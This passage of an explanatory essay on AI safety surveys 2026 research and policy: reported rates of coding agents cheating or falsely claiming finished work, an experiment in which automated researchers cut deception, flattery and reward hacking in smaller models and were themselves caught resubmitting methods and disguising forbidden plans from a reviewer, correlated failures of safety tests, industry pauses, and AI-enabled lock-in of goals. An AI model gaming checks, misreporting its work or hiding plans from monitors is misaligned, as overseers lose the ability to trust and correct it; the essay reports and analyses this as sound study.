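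None of this shows how often agents disobey in ordinary use, but some developers publish rates for situations that tempt a model to misbehave. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Most real tasks are possible, so the everyday rates are presumably much lower, but people will give more capable agents harder work.

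### Whether training can correct such faults

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that gives some grounds for optimism. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8, acting as an automated researcher, to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models. These included deception, flattering agreement with the user, and "reward hacking", which means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

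Five of these automated researchers worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a model with it, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

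A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The evaluator then combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 30% instead of 50%.

The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. They also worked on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the researchers optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

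Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each. The automated researchers beat the best human idea on all seven problems the people had worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the automated researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people had one attempt and couldn't revise it, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150.

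The reduction was partial. In side experiments on flattering agreement, the complete system closed 23% to 29% of the gap. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap because companies use such training to make agents persistent, and persistence seems to have been part of the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra.

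The automated researchers also cheated, and monitoring caught 39 attempts among 1,601 proposed methods. In 26 of these, the researcher resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final judgement on suspected cheating, and the researchers were mostly the same model, so one copy might have missed any trick that the other failed to recognise.

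In plans to automate alignment research, each generation of AI helps people decide whether the next is safe. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute, warn that this research includes many tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge badly. They argue that even if the AIs doing the research were honest, they could produce a convincing safety assessment that was badly wrong, because nobody can safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to do great harm. People have to rely on indirect tests and judge how much each one shows.

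Several tests may share a mistake, and Bowkis and colleagues consider this more likely when AI systems with the same training do the research. Suppose that each of five tests has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all five will pass it only once in 100,000 cases. If all five depend on the same mistaken assumption, they could all pass it one time in ten. A report listing five passes would look the same in both cases.

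The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can measure, partly because they share the worry about work that is hard to check. Their results are good evidence that developers can change a behaviour once they can measure it. But a superintelligence's most important behaviour would occur in circumstances that nobody had been able to test.

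### Pledges and pauses

Developers could give themselves more time to solve these problems by slowing down. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, and it brought the idea of a pause into public debate, but no leading company stopped.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to the technical case for the letter, but a weaker one to its other request, that laboratories and governments use the time to agree on safety rules. They could have negotiated inspections before a dangerous model existed.

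In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. That condition makes the promise weakest in a close race, when companies are also most tempted to cut corners.

An open letter in July called for "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei adopted the phrase in September. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group that was more capable but no better behaved could take over much of the internet.

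He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on standards and speed limits, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that evaluators have received less access than promised because the companies also want to protect their trade secrets.

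After the incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and using tools with them, until it had better precautions. This was a larger step than any letter had brought about, but OpenAI took it in response to a failure.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's main training run from November to January at the earliest, though no incident had prompted the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and that it would wait longer if the work wasn't ready. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued.

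*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even a six-week pause would halve a three-month lead.

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company's products kept appearing on time. Tech Trenches still believes Anthropic moved something, because the prospectus for the company's stock market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Evaluators inside the company could in principle settle such questions if they had enough access.

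### How much time a slowdown would buy

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. He wants Congress to require every leading company to wait about 60 to 90 days, to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate. He supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about a year to a year and a half, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September would greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are upper limits, since a company could continue research with its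 previous model while it waited.

Amodei (2026) maintains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But even his target of an extra year or two is longer than the American lead over Chinese models, which he puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Meeting it therefore requires either slowing China down or reaching an agreement with it. He favours both, through limits on chip exports and talks about safety.

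Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If China is determined to race anyway, he thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing. He and Dario Amodei disagree mainly about how long alignment will take, and nobody has a tested method for forecasting that.

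In *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, OpenAI proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, rather than limiting speed. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, companies would have to demonstrate reliable protections before moving up to the next level, starting with whether people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI suggested measuring a model's intelligence by how accurately it predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes their results hard to compare. A speed limit measured in days avoids that problem, but somebody still has to decide which models it covers.

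Companies may not be legally free to agree on either kind of limit. UA.News notes that competitors who agree to slow down could be accused of running a cartel, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law would settle whether companies can make such agreements.

The Trump administration has shown no interest in such a law. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that the president had rejected calls for restraint. He did sign a voluntary accord with six technology companies, which encourages companies to accept outside scrutiny but doesn't require any of them to slow down. Amodei also credits the White House with setting up a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, expected a coming shift in the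 balance of power in Washington to add to the pressure for restrictions.

By December 2026, some companies had shown that they would accept a delay of weeks, but none had shown that it would stop for a year while a rival kept going.

### How long a choice lasts

Some proposed destinations for superintelligence are meant to last for thousands of years. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines an objection to planning that far ahead. Longtermists hold that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very distant future. The objection is that those effects are so hard to predict that we should base our decisions on nearer ones.

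Part of the problem is making a choice last. If a choice has a 1% chance of being reversed each year, it survives *t* years with probability 0.99^*t*.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 10,000 years |

If a choice has a 1% chance of being reversed each year, it is worth about a century of its yearly benefits, even if civilisation lasts far longer. Later events can also make a choice irrelevant without reversing it. If a country abolishes a cruel practice that it would have abolished 50 years later anyway, the reform is worth 50 years of its benefits.

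The result changes a great deal if we don't know the rate. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the yearly risk of reversal is 1%, and a 1% chance that it is only 0.01%. The probability of surviving 1,000 years is then about 0.009, some 200 times higher than if we knew the risk was 1%. The expected duration is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 199 years, and about half of it comes from the less likely case.

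Tarsney reaches a mixed conclusion for this sort of reason. According to Thornley's *Summary*, longtermism withstands the challenge on some plausible views of the world, but on others it depends on whether people should let tiny probabilities of enormous benefits decide what they do. A person can accept all the arithmetic and still refuse to let such probabilities decide.

History is little help in choosing the rate. Tarsney observes that it is hard to find anyone who successfully predicted the future even a few centuries ahead, let alone the effects of their own choices. Founders of family fortunes may be a partial exception, because they could reasonably expect to make their distant heirs richer.

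Extinction is different because it is permanent. But preventing it this century achieves little in the long run if people die out in the next, so the benefit also depends on the risk staying low afterwards.

### When a choice becomes permanent

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman considered lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time. They argued that advanced AI could make reversal far less likely than in the past. Past regimes have ended because rulers died, successors wanted something else, officials disobeyed or the population rebelled. An AI doesn't age, and an institution staffed by AI systems could keep exact copies of its original goals and restore any system that drifted from them.

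Keeping copies of an institution's goals can make them much more likely to last. Suppose the goals are kept in a single record with a 1% chance of corruption each year. The record has about a 0.00004 chance of lasting 1,000 years. With three records, compared every year and repaired by majority vote, the goals are lost only if at least two records fail in the same year. The chance of that is about 0.0003 per year, so the goals survive 1,000 years with probability 0.74. With five records, the probability rises to 0.99.

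The calculation assumes that the records fail independently. Extra copies don't protect an institution from a flaw they all share, or from a stronger rival. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore make their forecast conditional on developers knowing how to make AI reliably pursue a given goal, and on the institution being powerful enough to fend off any challenger. They argue that lock-in would then be feasible for millions of years or more, but not that it is inevitable.

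If they are right, reliable alignment is useful to anyone who wants to hold a course, including a dictator. An AI with an unintended goal could use the same methods to preserve it. Five identical records protect a moral mistake as effectively as a wise decision.

A wrong choice does far more harm if it is permanent. A hypothetical society with 1,000 years ahead of it has a 70% chance of picking good institutions today and a 90% chance after 50 years of thought. Each year under good institutions counts as 1 and each year under bad ones as 0. If the society chooses today and can revise its choice after 50 years, the expected total is 0.7 × 50 + 0.9 × 950 = 890. If today's choice is permanent, the expected total is 0.7 × 1,000 = 700.

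The society might instead put off any permanent choice for 50 years, as MacAskill's idea of viatopia recommends. If each of those years is worth a half, it can expect a total value of 25 + 855 = 880, assuming nobody else imposes a permanent choice in the meantime. If such a takeover would make the whole future worth nothing, waiting is better than choosing today only if the society has at least an 80% chance of avoiding one for 50 years. A 1% yearly risk of a takeover leaves a chance of about 61%, so people would have to keep the yearly risk below about 0.46% for waiting to be better.
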